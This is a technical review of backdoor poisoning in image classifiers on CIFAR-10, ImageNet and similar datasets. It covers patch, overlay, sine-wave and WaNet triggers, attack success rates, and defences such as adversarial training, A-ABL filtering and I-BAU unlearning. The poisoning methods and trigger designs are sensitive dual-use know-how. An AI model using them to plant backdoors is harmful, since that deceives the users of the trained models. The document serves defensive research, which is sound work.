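The condition on S fails badly for patches under the usual L∞ budgets, although Wei and colleagues call it mild because attackers want triggers that people won't notice. Gao and colleagues used L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Overwriting a black pixel with a white one changes its values by 255/255, about 16 times the largest of these budgets.

Some faint triggers also exceed the largest budget. An overlay with mixing weight α changes each value by at most α, so a weight of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 25/255. The sine wave changes values by up to 20/255, which is slightly over the budget.

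A much larger L∞ budget can't solve the problem. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same mid-grey square, because no colour value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. The model can give that square only one class, so images of two different classes can't both have L∞ radii above 0.5. Even on a grey corner, the black-and-white patch has an L∞ length of 0.5, so no useful classifier can have a radius larger than the patch for all its classes. The L2 norm is more favourable to the defender because the patch covers only 27 of the 3,072 values.

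Attackers can also use a longer trigger at test time than in training. Turner and colleagues poisoned images with faint patches that shifted pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 levels, then also tested the models with the full-strength patch. Over 27 values, the faint patches have L2 lengths of about 0.33, 0.65 and 1.3. A radius of 2.0 would cover all three but not the full-strength patch, which can be as long as 5.2. The t in the inequalities is the trigger's length at the time of the attack, so measuring it from the training data may give too low a figure.

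*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) describes a similar mismatch. Clean-label attacks of the kind it studies keep their changes to training images within 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255, but some use an unrestricted patch as the trigger. To compare attacks on equal terms, the paper replaces a trigger that exceeds the limit with a whole-image pattern that stays within it and has nearly the same effect on a network. An attacker can therefore partly choose whether a trigger fits inside S.

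### Sufficient, but not necessary

When the trigger lies outside S, the proposition gives no bound, but the defence can still work. The boundary is farther away than r in most directions, so a trigger longer than r may not reach it.

Wei and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models using an L∞ limit of 0.2 (51/255). The repair worked against the warping trigger WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the trigger's average L∞ length was 0.172, within the limit. It failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the average was 0.348, which they attribute to the trigger's size.

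Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same method removed a white corner patch on both datasets. A white patch changes any colour value below 0.8 by more than the limit, so it falls outside S on most images. Its ASR still fell from 95.0% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Gao and colleagues also suppressed a 3×3 patch with an L∞ budget of 16/255, far below the patch's length.

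A likely reason is that a faint version of the patch fits inside the budget. If the network responds to a patch at 20% strength, an adversarial attack can find that faint pattern, and training against it also weakens the response to the full patch. Two results in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that also tests repair methods, are consistent with this. In backdoored models, projected gradient descent tends to push images into the backdoor's target class even when the attack doesn't specify a class. The L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute differences, also had no significant advantage over L2 against triggers that change only a few pixels. The choice of norm should matter more if the repair had to cover the whole trigger.

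It isn't obvious how small pixel changes could produce a faint version of a warp, because a warp moves content already in the image. That might explain why the WaNet backdoor survived on Tiny ImageNet when the larger patch backdoor did not, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

### Budgets, averages and estimates

The inequalities need a true radius for each image, but published robustness figures are usually something else, such as the training budget ε. This budget sets how far the training searches, and the model may not become robust over that distance. For a ResNet-18 adversarially trained in the L∞ norm, *Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports an average distance to the boundary that was smaller than ε. The true average was probably smaller still, because the paper used DeepFool, which tends to overestimate the distance. Yan and Weng found the reverse with a tiny budget. A defender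 who sets ε just above the trigger length therefore can't assume that r also exceeds that length.

The average radius can exceed the trigger length even when many images are unprotected. If half the clean images have a radius of 1 and the other half have a radius of 5, the average is 3. That is more than the patch length of 2.6, but the patch may still work on the half with a radius of 1. The share of images with a radius above t is therefore more useful than the average. The second inequality does hold for averages. Over the images on which the trigger works, the average of r′ is at most the average trigger length minus the average of r.

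Estimating r with attacks can overstate the guarantee, because attacks give an upper bound on r and the guarantee needs a lower bound. The risk bound has a similar problem. If an attack misses changes in S that would fool the model, the measured adversarial risk is lower than the true risk, so the ASR can exceed the measured risk without contradicting the proposition.

Robustness to random noise is even weaker evidence, because a trigger can change an image's class even when most other small changes don't. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) seeks a definition of a backdoor in which the trigger is a small change, but clean images and trigger inputs keep their classes under small changes. Taken strictly, these requirements conflict when the trigger is no larger than the changes the model should withstand, because adding the trigger changes the clean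 image's class and removing it changes the trigger input's class. The paper therefore requires only that most small changes leave the class alone, which is possible when images have thousands of dimensions.

If the boundary is flat and 0.25 away from a CIFAR-10 image, the earlier formula shows that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image across it in only 0.6% of attempts, even though the noise has an L2 length of about 5.5, twice that of the patch. A trigger moves the image towards the boundary much more directly than random noise does, so robustness to noise does not guarantee robustness to a trigger.

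The certified radius of a smoothed classifier is a valid lower limit on r. If it exceeds t, the first inequality applies to the smoothed classifier. But a certified radius of 2.6 is hard to reach. If the two leading classes share all the votes, more than 99.99999% of the noisy copies must agree when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white, more than 99.5% must agree.

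### Certifying the training process

*RAB* takes a different approach and certifies the training process. The method has three steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to all the training images, and repeat this to make many noisy versions of the dataset.
2. Train one model on each version.
3. Classify a test image by a vote among the models. Each model first adds its own fixed noise pattern to the test image, since it has only seen noisy images in training.

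Suppose that the attacker put one pattern of L2 length ‖δ‖ on m training images. Let p₁ and p₂ be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote and an upper limit on the runner-up's. The answer is certain to be the same as without the patterns if

‖δ‖ < (σ / 2√m) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This is the formula for the certified radius with an extra √m in the denominator, so an attacker who poisons four times as many images halves the size of the largest pattern the method can certify. The first inequality does not contain √m, so the number of poisoned images makes no difference once r exceeds t.

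On CIFAR-10, the *RAB* experiments used σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models. Even if all 1,000 agree, the confidence limit on p₁ is about 0.993, which allows a pattern of length up to 0.49 if only one image is poisoned. With the 75 poisoned images that were enough for Turner and colleagues' attack, the maximum length falls to about 0.06, and the 3×3 patch is more than forty times that length.

The triggers in those experiments had an L2 length of 0.1, which for a single pixel means shifting each of its three colour values by about 15 levels out of 255. The test counted only trigger inputs that had fooled an ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the method certified the correct class for about 24% of them and in practice classified about 43% correctly. Clean accuracy was about 57%, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. These models were fine-tuned on only 0.1% of the training set (50 images), so their accuracies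 aren't comparable with those of fully trained networks.

The certificate guarantees the same prediction as training on images without the attacker's patterns but with the attacker's labels, so the certified answer may be wrong. It also doesn't limit how close the trigger input lies to a decision boundary, because it covers changes to the training images but not further changes to the test image.

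## Does adversarial training on poisoned data block a backdoor or strengthen it?

Adversarial training on poisoned data can block a backdoor or strengthen it, depending mostly on whether the training perturbations can damage the trigger. Patch triggers tend to survive the usual small L∞ perturbations, and the network often learns them more readily than in ordinary training. Faint overlays and warps mostly stop working as triggers. The training protects any labels the attacker supplied along with the correct ones.

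### Experiments in which backdoors grew stronger

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), the best-known evidence against adversarial training, Weng, Lee and Wu trained two copies of the same network on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. Their clean-label attack placed a sticker in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images, 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they didn't distort the images first, so the attack was fairly weak against ordinary training. Adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 of the full pixel range on MNIST.

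| Dataset | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack from 0% to 48.9%, as intended. The adversarially trained networks were also much easier to control with the sticker.

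The attack poisoned 5% of the training examples. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or half of the target class, which is a lot for an attacker to control. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a single class can't supply 5% of the training images, and the rate must be defined differently there.

Certified training had the same effect. Weng and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which bounds how far any change within the budget could move each unit's output and trains the network to classify correctly even in the worst case. ASR on MNIST rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor already worked almost perfectly at 5% poisoning, so they reduced the rate to 0.5%, and ASR then rose from 81.8% to 100%. That CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of only 50.8%.

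Adversarial training made some attacks dangerous that had barely worked against ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a one-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. The ASR of the 3×3 sticker on only 1% of the training images rose from 15.2% to 88.9%, and that of a sticker placed in random corners rose from 31.4% to 95.1%. The increases on ImageNet were often smaller. A 7×7 sticker reached only 18.2% there, and the ordinary network hardly responded to it.

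This result still shapes how researchers describe the field. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a theoretical study of backdoors used as watermarks, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) summarise the experiments as showing that models made robust to some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. They cite five studies for this, but not the later work by Gao and colleagues, which found cases of the opposite.

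### Why a robust network might learn the trigger

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features a robust network uses. Photographs contain many non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. An ordinary network uses them, but adversarial training makes them unreliable, so the network has to depend on features that survive every change within the budget. A black-and-white sticker is one such feature, because no allowed change can hide it if each colour value can move by only 8 levels out of 255. In the poisoned data, the sticker also always comes with the target label.

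To support this, they compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The adversarially trained network's map followed recognisable shapes more closely than the ordinary network's did. Such maps illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

The clean-label setting probably adds to the effect. Turner and colleagues had to distort images to make their pattern the easier cue, but adversarial training keeps distorting every training image, so the attacker doesn't have to.

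One of Weng and colleagues' own results complicates the explanation. They tested a trigger that sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, which they regard as a non-robust feature because people hardly notice it. Adversarial training still raised its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This is less surprising if a robust feature is one that survives perturbations within the L∞ budget, since setting a pixel's blue value to zero can change it by up to 255 levels.

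The results for denoising layers, which are meant to filter adversarial noise out of a network's internal features, are harder to explain. Without adversarial training, these layers gave no robustness to attack on CIFAR-10, yet ASR rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, a network with both denoising layers and adversarial training was 90.6% accurate under attack, but its ASR was only 20.8%, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%. Robustness and ASR usually rose together in these experiments, but either could rise without much change in the other.

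Adversarial training had mixed effects on other defences. Two methods that use the network's internal activations to find poisoned images did no better than chance on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. With half the target class poisoned, about half of the images they removed were poisoned. But neural cleansing, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the finished model to ignore it, became more effective. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 39.3% in the ordinary network and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary networks had dirty-label backdoors and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label backdoors.

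### Larger budgets and shifted pixels

Gao and colleagues varied the budget more systematically, on CIFAR-10, and found that raising it can first strengthen a patch backdoor and then block it. They put a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images, again with clean labels. ASR rose with the L∞ budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, ASR was close to zero and clean accuracy was about 70%.

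They conclude that Weng and colleagues missed the reversal by ignoring the budget. That is a little unfair, since Weng and colleagues report the same trend at other budgets, though they may not have gone high enough. The reversal has no firm explanation. Training against faint copies of the patch might weaken the response to the full one, as suggested earlier, but then it's unclear why smaller budgets made the backdoor stronger. Whatever the explanation, a defence that misclassifies three clean images in ten would rarely be worth using.

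Spatial adversarial training worked much better. Its inner attack moves pixels small distances, instead of altering their colours, to find the warp that raises the loss most. With a spatial budget of 0.025, ASR fell to about zero and clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Results were similar for two other patch attacks.

Gao and colleagues suggest that warping easily distorts a patch, and a checkerboard illustrates how. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as is common in warping software, a budget of 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel on a 32-pixel-wide image. A sideways shift of that size mixes each pixel with its neighbour in a ratio of 60 to 40, so inside a checkerboard, white (1) becomes 0.6 and black (0) becomes 0.4. Adding an equal vertical shift gives 0.52 and 0.48, which almost erases the pattern. A bird's wing hardly changes because it is many pixels wide. By this reasoning, a plain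 white square would blur only at its edges, so the result may depend partly on how many of the test patches were checkerboards.

Defending against dirty-label patches required a larger spatial budget. At a budget of 0.075, spatial training blocked the backdoor at most poisoning rates but failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues argue that few attackers could alter that much of a real training set.

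For whole-image triggers, the result reverses, and L∞ training generally works better than spatial training. An L∞ budget of 4/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor triggered by a Hello Kitty picture overlaid at 10% strength, even though the overlay exceeds that budget. At 8/255, training also removed backdoors that used overlays of up to 15% strength and weakened one that used a 20% overlay. Removing the sine-wave backdoor required a budget of 12/255, which left clean accuracy at about 78%. Spatial training failed against both the overlay and the wave, because moving pixels by a fraction of their width barely affects a smooth pattern that covers the whole image. WaNet's warp was fragile, and either kind of training defeated it.

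Random changes take much less computation than adversarial ones, but they were less effective for the same loss of accuracy. Against the overlay, ASR was below 5% with adversarial training at 4/255 and 31% with random noise at 16/255, and clean accuracy was about 87% in both cases. A 2022 preprint by Gao and colleagues gives a similar comparison for a patch and warps. Spatial adversarial training left an ASR of 3.0%, whereas random warps that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left 45.0%. Most random changes leave the trigger readable, while changes chosen to raise the loss tend to damage whatever the network relies on most.

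### Combining the two kinds of change

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind of change to train against, so Gao and colleagues combine the different kinds in a method called composite adversarial training.

1. Find the small warp that raises the loss most.
2. Replace it with a weighted mixture of that warp and a random one, with 80% of the weight on the adversarial warp, and apply the mixture to the image.
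3. Find the L∞ change that raises the loss most on the warped image, and mix it with random noise in the same proportion.
4. Update the network on the altered image with its original label.

The random part is meant to protect clean accuracy. In separate tests, giving it 10% of the weight raised accuracy by one or two percentage points with little effect on ASR. At 40%, the training no longer stopped most of the backdoors.

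In their preprint, Gao and colleagues report that adversarial training with small budgets of 2/255 for colour and 0.025 for position cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven triggers on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, with no trigger above 5.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, average ASR fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but a random-noise overlay still had an ASR of 22.9%. Average clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%.

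The warps seem to be essential against patches. Gao and colleagues also paired L∞ changes with "perceptual" ones, measured by the distance between a network's internal features for the original and changed images. That combination stopped overlays and WaNet but not patches, while every combination that included warps defended against all four attacks tested.

The method is weaker at high poisoning rates. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues used larger budgets (4/255 and 0.05) and brought almost every ASR below 10%, with the sine wave as the exception. When they raised the share of images with a patch to 5% or 10%, the method greatly reduced ASR but didn't remove the backdoor. This is probably because a network that ignores the trigger misclassifies nearly all the dirty-label poisoned images. These errors add little to the training loss at 1% poisoning but ten times as much at 10%,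 so learning the trigger reduces the loss far more.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to design poisoned images for it. Gao and colleagues tested this against L∞ adversarial training at 8/255. They adversarially retrained a stand-in model and adjusted the poisoned images to suit it. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 3%, but the same attack reached at most 48.7% against an ordinary network, so the low ASR is weak evidence that a better-designed attack would also fail.

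### Training against simulated poisons

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training, which ordinarily prepares a network for altered test images, to prepare it for altered training images. The method carries out a small poisoning attack on each batch. It randomly divides the batch into "poisons" and "targets", picks a wrong label for the targets, and alters the poisons so that learning from them would push the network towards that label for the targets. It then trains the network on both groups with their original labels. The network repeatedly sees images like those an attacker would make, alongside correctly labelled examples of the images the attacker wants it to misclassify.

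Most of their tests concern targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify one chosen image without any trigger. The method reduced the success rate of one such attack from 90% to 0% over 20 trials. They also tested a hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the poisoned images carry faint changes and the trigger patch appears only at test time. Its success rate fell from 55.6% to 24.8% when the defence simulated that attack, and to 3.3% when it simulated a stronger one.

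For visible patches, the method pastes the same random patch on pairs of images from the batch and keeps their correct labels, which trains the network not to associate a patch with a class. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two 4×4 patches, a noisy checkerboard and a Firefox logo. In each test, the patch was on 5% of the training data, all from a single class.

| Patches simulated in training | ASR, checkerboard | ASR, logo | Clean accuracy |
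|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | about 92% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | about 92% |
| Larger random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% | about 89% |
| Optimised to do most damage | 62.7% | 79.9% | about 92% |
| Cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | about 91% |

Noise patches helped mainly against the noisy trigger. Patches cut from other photographs helped against both triggers, probably because they vary more, but the backdoor still worked, with an ASR of about 25%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which is an advantage over L∞ and spatial training.

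The optimised patches in this table had almost no effect, although they took over six hours to train, compared with 17 minutes for the cut-out patches. This is surprising because Gao and colleagues found the opposite, that adversarial changes work better than random ones. One possible explanation is that the most damaging patch is hard to find by optimisation, as Geiping and colleagues point out. A poor search might return similar patches repeatedly, which would teach the network less than a varied random sample.

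Pasting in pieces of other photographs is equivalent to CutMix, an existing way of adding variety to training data. Gao and colleagues also tested CutMix and found that it weakened clean-label patch attacks but did far less against dirty-label ones. Since Geiping and colleagues' patch attack used images from one class, their result may not hold for an attacker who changes labels.

### Removing robust triggers before training

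If adversarial training stops fragile triggers and strengthens robust ones, a defender could try to remove the robust ones first. Zhao and Wressnegger's *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2024) uses this idea in A-ABL, a three-stage method that needs no clean images.

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), so that it learns any backdoor.
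2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255 in five steps. Discard the images whose loss stays low, which are the ones the attack couldn't move to another class. A standard algorithm sets the cutoff from the distribution of losses.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8/255.

Stage 2 depends on the stability of trigger inputs described earlier. The method also discards some clean images, but this is acceptable because it is meant to remove robust triggers, not to sort the data perfectly.

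Zhao and Wressnegger found the same split as Gao and colleagues. For most of their attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, then adversarially trained at 8/255 without any filtering. ASR was 100% for a BadNets patch, 3.4% for an overlay and 3.6% for WaNet. Results were similar on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, although the overlay's ASR was 13.7% on traffic signs.

Against patches, the defence worked because of filtering. On CIFAR-10, filtering kept 82% of the data and reduced the share of BadNets images from 10% to 0.13%, or from 5,000 images to about 54. Adversarial training on the remaining data left an ASR of 1.3%. For the overlay, the share of poisoned images stayed at 10% after filtering, and an ordinary network trained on the filtered data had an ASR of almost 100%. Adversarial training then reduced the ASR to 2.6%.

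IAB, an attack whose trigger pattern varies from image to image, needed both filtering and adversarial training. Under adversarial training alone, its ASR was 99.8%. Filtering left only about 130 poisoned images, but these still gave an ordinary network an ASR of 99.9%. Adversarial training after filtering lowered the ASR to 6.9%, still the highest of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy with both stages was 82.9%, almost the same as with adversarial training alone.

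A-ABL also worked at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. At 20%, ASR stayed below 8% for every tested trigger except WaNet, where it was 14.3% and clean accuracy fell to 72.2%. WaNet adds two warped images with correct labels for every poisoned one, so at that rate the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

Two experiments, one of them described earlier, conflict on how robust patch triggers are. Zhao and Wressnegger found that images with patches were much harder to move out of the target class than images with overlays or warps, whereas Yin and colleagues found that patches took fewer attack steps than warps. Both studies used CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, but their attacks differed in step size and budget. How well a filter separates robust triggers from fragile ones may therefore depend on how the defender attacks the images. A-ABL has some protection against this, since a trigger that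 gets through the filter because it is fragile under a budget of 2/255 still has to survive training at 8/255.

### When training loss can reveal poisoning

In theory, adversarial training should also be able to warn the defender. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a defender can either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or discover that the training set is corrupt. They consider two classes, such as "ship" and "bird", and an attacker who puts a trigger on ships and labels them "bird". Let F be the set of triggers the attacker might use, including the option of no trigger. The robust loss of a classifier h on a training set S is

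L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of [ 1 if h(T(x)) ≠ y for some T in F, otherwise 0 ],

the share of training images that at least one allowed trigger causes h to misclassify.

With enough poisoned images, no classifier can bring this robust loss close to zero. To have no loss on the clean ships, h must output "ship" for them under every trigger in F, including the attacker's. If there are enough clean ships, h will do the same for new ones, including most of the ships the attacker used. But the attacker labelled those images "bird", so "ship" counts as an error. The defender trains for the lowest robust loss possible and rejects the dataset if that loss is still high.

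If the robust loss is low, the classifier is safe even if some poisoned images are present. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned and the robust loss is 2%, or 200 images. Even if all 200 are clean, any trigger in F can fool the classifier on at most 200 of the 9,900 clean images, or about 2%. With enough data, the figure for new images will be similar.

The theorem needs several strong assumptions.

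- The defender knows F, and no trigger in F changes an image's true class.
- The defender can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss. Manoj and Blum note that this may be computationally intractable.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. This ensures that a low loss on enough training images carries over to new ones.
- The training set contains enough clean images.

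The first assumption is the same containment condition that patches violate under the usual L∞ budgets. Weng and colleagues' MNIST result doesn't contradict the theorem because it doesn't meet this assumption. Their network was 93.4% accurate under L∞ attacks but had an ASR of 67.2%, because a sticker that turns black pixels white changes them by far more than the budget of 0.3.

A high loss is also hard to interpret on real photographs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger's adversarially trained network classified only 45% of test images correctly under attack. Training loss is usually lower than test loss, but a defender would still need to know how much loss is normal before treating any excess as a sign of poisoning.

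Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST, where robust training works well. Robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, and classifiers with low training loss also had low robust loss on test images. They left open to what extent adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning more generally. A chapter of Manoj's *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) returns to the theory, and its neural network experiments also use MNIST.

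A second pair of theorems connects robust training to filtering. If a defender can remove enough poisoned images to make a low robust loss possible while keeping nearly all the clean ones, robust training on the remaining images gives a classifier that resists every trigger in F. This holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, any learning method that produces such a classifier from poisoned data can be turned into a filter, if the method tolerates twice the share of poisoned images that the filter must handle. A-ABL also filters the data before robust training, but it lacks the guarantee because its filter looks for robust triggers and leaves the fragile ones in.

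### Backdoors with no trigger to disrupt

Semantic backdoors respond to a category of images unrelated to the classifier's task. For example, an attacker adds photographs of furniture to the "bird" class in an animal classifier's training data, and the model then labels new furniture pictures "bird". In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) created such backdoors in CIFAR-10 models by adding images from a group of related CIFAR-100 classes to one randomly chosen class. For models trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used images from another ImageNet class.

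For each dataset, they trained 14 poisoned models normally, 14 adversarially at 4/255 and 14 adversarially at 8/255. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of new images from the added category that the model puts in the poisoned class. It was close to the model's clean accuracy in every group, and at chance level in models without the backdoor.

Adversarial training creates no pressure to remove a backdoor of this kind. The conflict described earlier arises when a poisoned image lies close to a clean one with a different label, and the furniture pictures aren't close to the ship pictures. Training makes the label "bird" stable around the furniture pictures and the label "ship" stable around the ship pictures, and these two regions don't overlap.

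However, the poisoned models were slightly easier to detect after adversarial training. Berta and colleagues compared each model's outputs with those of models they knew to be clean. On CIFAR-10, with their best settings, they correctly sorted all 28 adversarially trained models into clean and poisoned, but made about two errors after ordinary training. On Imagenette, separation was perfect after adversarial training at 4/255, but at 8/255 it was no better than after ordinary training.

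### Results by trigger and type of training

The table lists the main results on CIFAR-10. Where the source gives the ASR after ordinary training, it appears in brackets.

| Trigger | Changes used in training | Budget | Poisoned share | ASR after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, clean-label | L∞ | 8/255 | 5% | 99.9% (64.1%) | Weng and colleagues |
| One pixel, clean-label | L∞ | 8/255 | 5% | 69.8% (31.1%) | Weng and colleagues |
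| 3×3 patch, clean-label | L∞ | 12/255 | 0.5% | 100% | Gao and colleagues |
| 3×3 patch, clean-label | L∞ | 16/255 | 0.5% | Near 0%, with clean accuracy about 70% | Gao and colleagues |
| 3×3 patch, clean-label | Spatial | 0.025 | 0.5% | Near 0%, with clean accuracy about 85% | Gao and colleagues |
| 3×3 patch, dirty-label | Spatial and L∞ | 0.025 and 2/255 | 1% | 2.6% (100%) | Gao and colleagues |
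| Patch, dirty-label | L∞ | 8/255 | 10% | 100% | Zhao and Wressnegger |
| Patch, dirty-label | L∞ after filtering | 8/255 | 10% | 1.3% | Zhao and Wressnegger |
| 4×4 checkerboard, one class | Patches cut from other images | None set | 5% | 25.8% (69.9%) | Geiping and colleagues |
| Overlay at 10% strength | L∞ | 4/255 | 5% | 4.6% (98.5%) | Gao and colleagues |
| Overlay at 10% strength | Spatial | 0.1 | 5% | Backdoor remains | Gao and colleagues |
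| Sine wave | L∞ | 12/255 | 1% | Near 0%, with clean accuracy about 78% | Gao and colleagues |
| WaNet warp | L∞ | 8/255 | 10% | 3.6% | Zhao and Wressnegger |
| Unrelated image category | L∞ | 4/255 or 8/255 | One added category | Close to clean accuracy | Berta and colleagues |

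## How is a backdoored model repaired by pushing classes apart?

A defender who repairs a trained model with clean images needs a substitute for the unknown trigger. Several repair methods search for a single change that moves many images into a wrong class, then train the model to keep the true labels despite that change. This pushes the classes apart, meaning that it takes a larger change than before to move images between them. Depending on the method, the change is to the pixels, the network's internal features or the scores it gives each class.

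### Why look for a shared change?

Standard adversarial training searches for a separate change to each image, and that change may have nothing to do with the trigger. For example, the corner patch of length 2.6 starts to work at 20% strength, so it moves a picture of a ship a distance of about 0.5 before the model labels it "bird". If the same picture lies only 0.3 from the boundary with "plane", the search will probably find a change towards "plane" instead. The nearest wrong class might be "truck" for the next ship and "cat" for a dog. Training against all these changes enlarges each image's robustness radius a little, but the model may rarely train on anything that resembles the patch.

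A single change that works on ships, dogs and trucks can't depend on the details of one picture. The trigger in a backdoored model is such a change, so a search for one change that works across many images is likely to find it, or something with a similar effect. A directed search, which looks for the smallest change into one named class, also can't stop at the nearest wrong class. The advantage is a matter of degree, because *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found that projected gradient descent tends to push images into the target class even without being directed there.

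Shared changes can also be much larger than separate ones. Separate changes of L2 length 10 could turn low-contrast CIFAR-10 photographs into plain grey squares, the same problem that rules out very large L∞ budgets. A single pattern can't erase every photograph, because one that greys out a particular photograph leaves a faint negative of it on the others. The defender can therefore allow shared changes large enough to include the 3×3 patch, whose L2 length is at most 5.2.

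### One pattern for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote the search for a shared pattern as a min-max problem:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Here the maximum is outside the average, so a single δ has to raise the average loss over all n clean images, whereas in adversarial training the maximum is inside and each image gets its own δ. The experiments used the L2 norm with C = 10. A larger distance in this sense means that a pattern needs a larger norm to mislead the model on many images at once.

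The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search is for any misclassification rather than for one into a particular class. It therefore requires no assumption about the number of triggers or target classes.

One way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst pattern for the current weights and updating the weights against it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations, which are changes that each fool a model on most images. ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied widely between runs.

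Zeng and colleagues partly blame the existing algorithm for adding together changes found for single images, which can cancel each other out. The weight update causes further trouble because it treats the pattern as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this when the pattern is the exact maximum, but in practice the search stops short of it. This is the more serious problem, because the basic form of the theorem doesn't require a convex loss, although Zeng and colleagues object that it does.

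Their own method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), takes into account that the pattern would change with the weights. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss and δ(θ) the pattern that the search returns for weights θ. The full gradient is

∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H.

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the pattern stays fixed, and the second is the effect of the pattern changing in response to the new weights. At an exact maximum inside the budget, ∇_δ H is zero, so the second term vanishes and the alternating method has the right gradient. When the search stops early, the second term corrects the gradient. Zeng and colleagues call the sum of the two terms the implicit hypergradient.

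The difficult part is ∂δ/∂θ, which describes how thousands of pixel values respond to millions of weights. The implicit function theorem gives it as

∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H,

and I-BAU approximates the product it needs with a few rounds of an iterative solver. One round of the repair then goes as follows.

1. Start with an empty pattern and take a few gradient steps that raise the average loss.
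2. Estimate how the pattern would respond to a change in the weights.
3. Update the weights with the full gradient.

The formula for ∂δ/∂θ strictly holds only where ∇_δ H is zero, and there the correction has no effect. Zeng and colleagues defend using it elsewhere as an approximation by pointing out that related optimisation methods still work with rough estimates of curvature. Their convergence proof also assumes strong convexity, which neural networks lack, so the case for the method is mainly experimental. In the same patch experiment, ASR fell quickly and more smoothly, and a single weight update stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell below 20% in about seven seconds on average.

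Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against eleven attacks. For seven of them, including a patch, an overlay and several faint additive patterns, they poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. ASR fell from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, and clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82% and 84%. The hardest trigger to remove was a smooth pattern designed to leave few traces in the image's frequencies. On traffic signs, ASR was at most 5.2% and clean accuracy at least 97.7%. The other four attacks used a warp, an input-dependent trigger, a semantic trigger and a hidden trigger, and Zeng and colleagues describe I-BAU as effective against these too.

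The method also worked when the attacker had many targets, although clean accuracy fell more. With seven triggers aimed at seven different CIFAR-10 classes, average ASR fell from 98.4% to 13.0% and clean accuracy from 86.0% to 77.4%. Neural Cleanse, which relies on reconstructing triggers, found none in this model because it is based on the assumption that only a few classes are targets.

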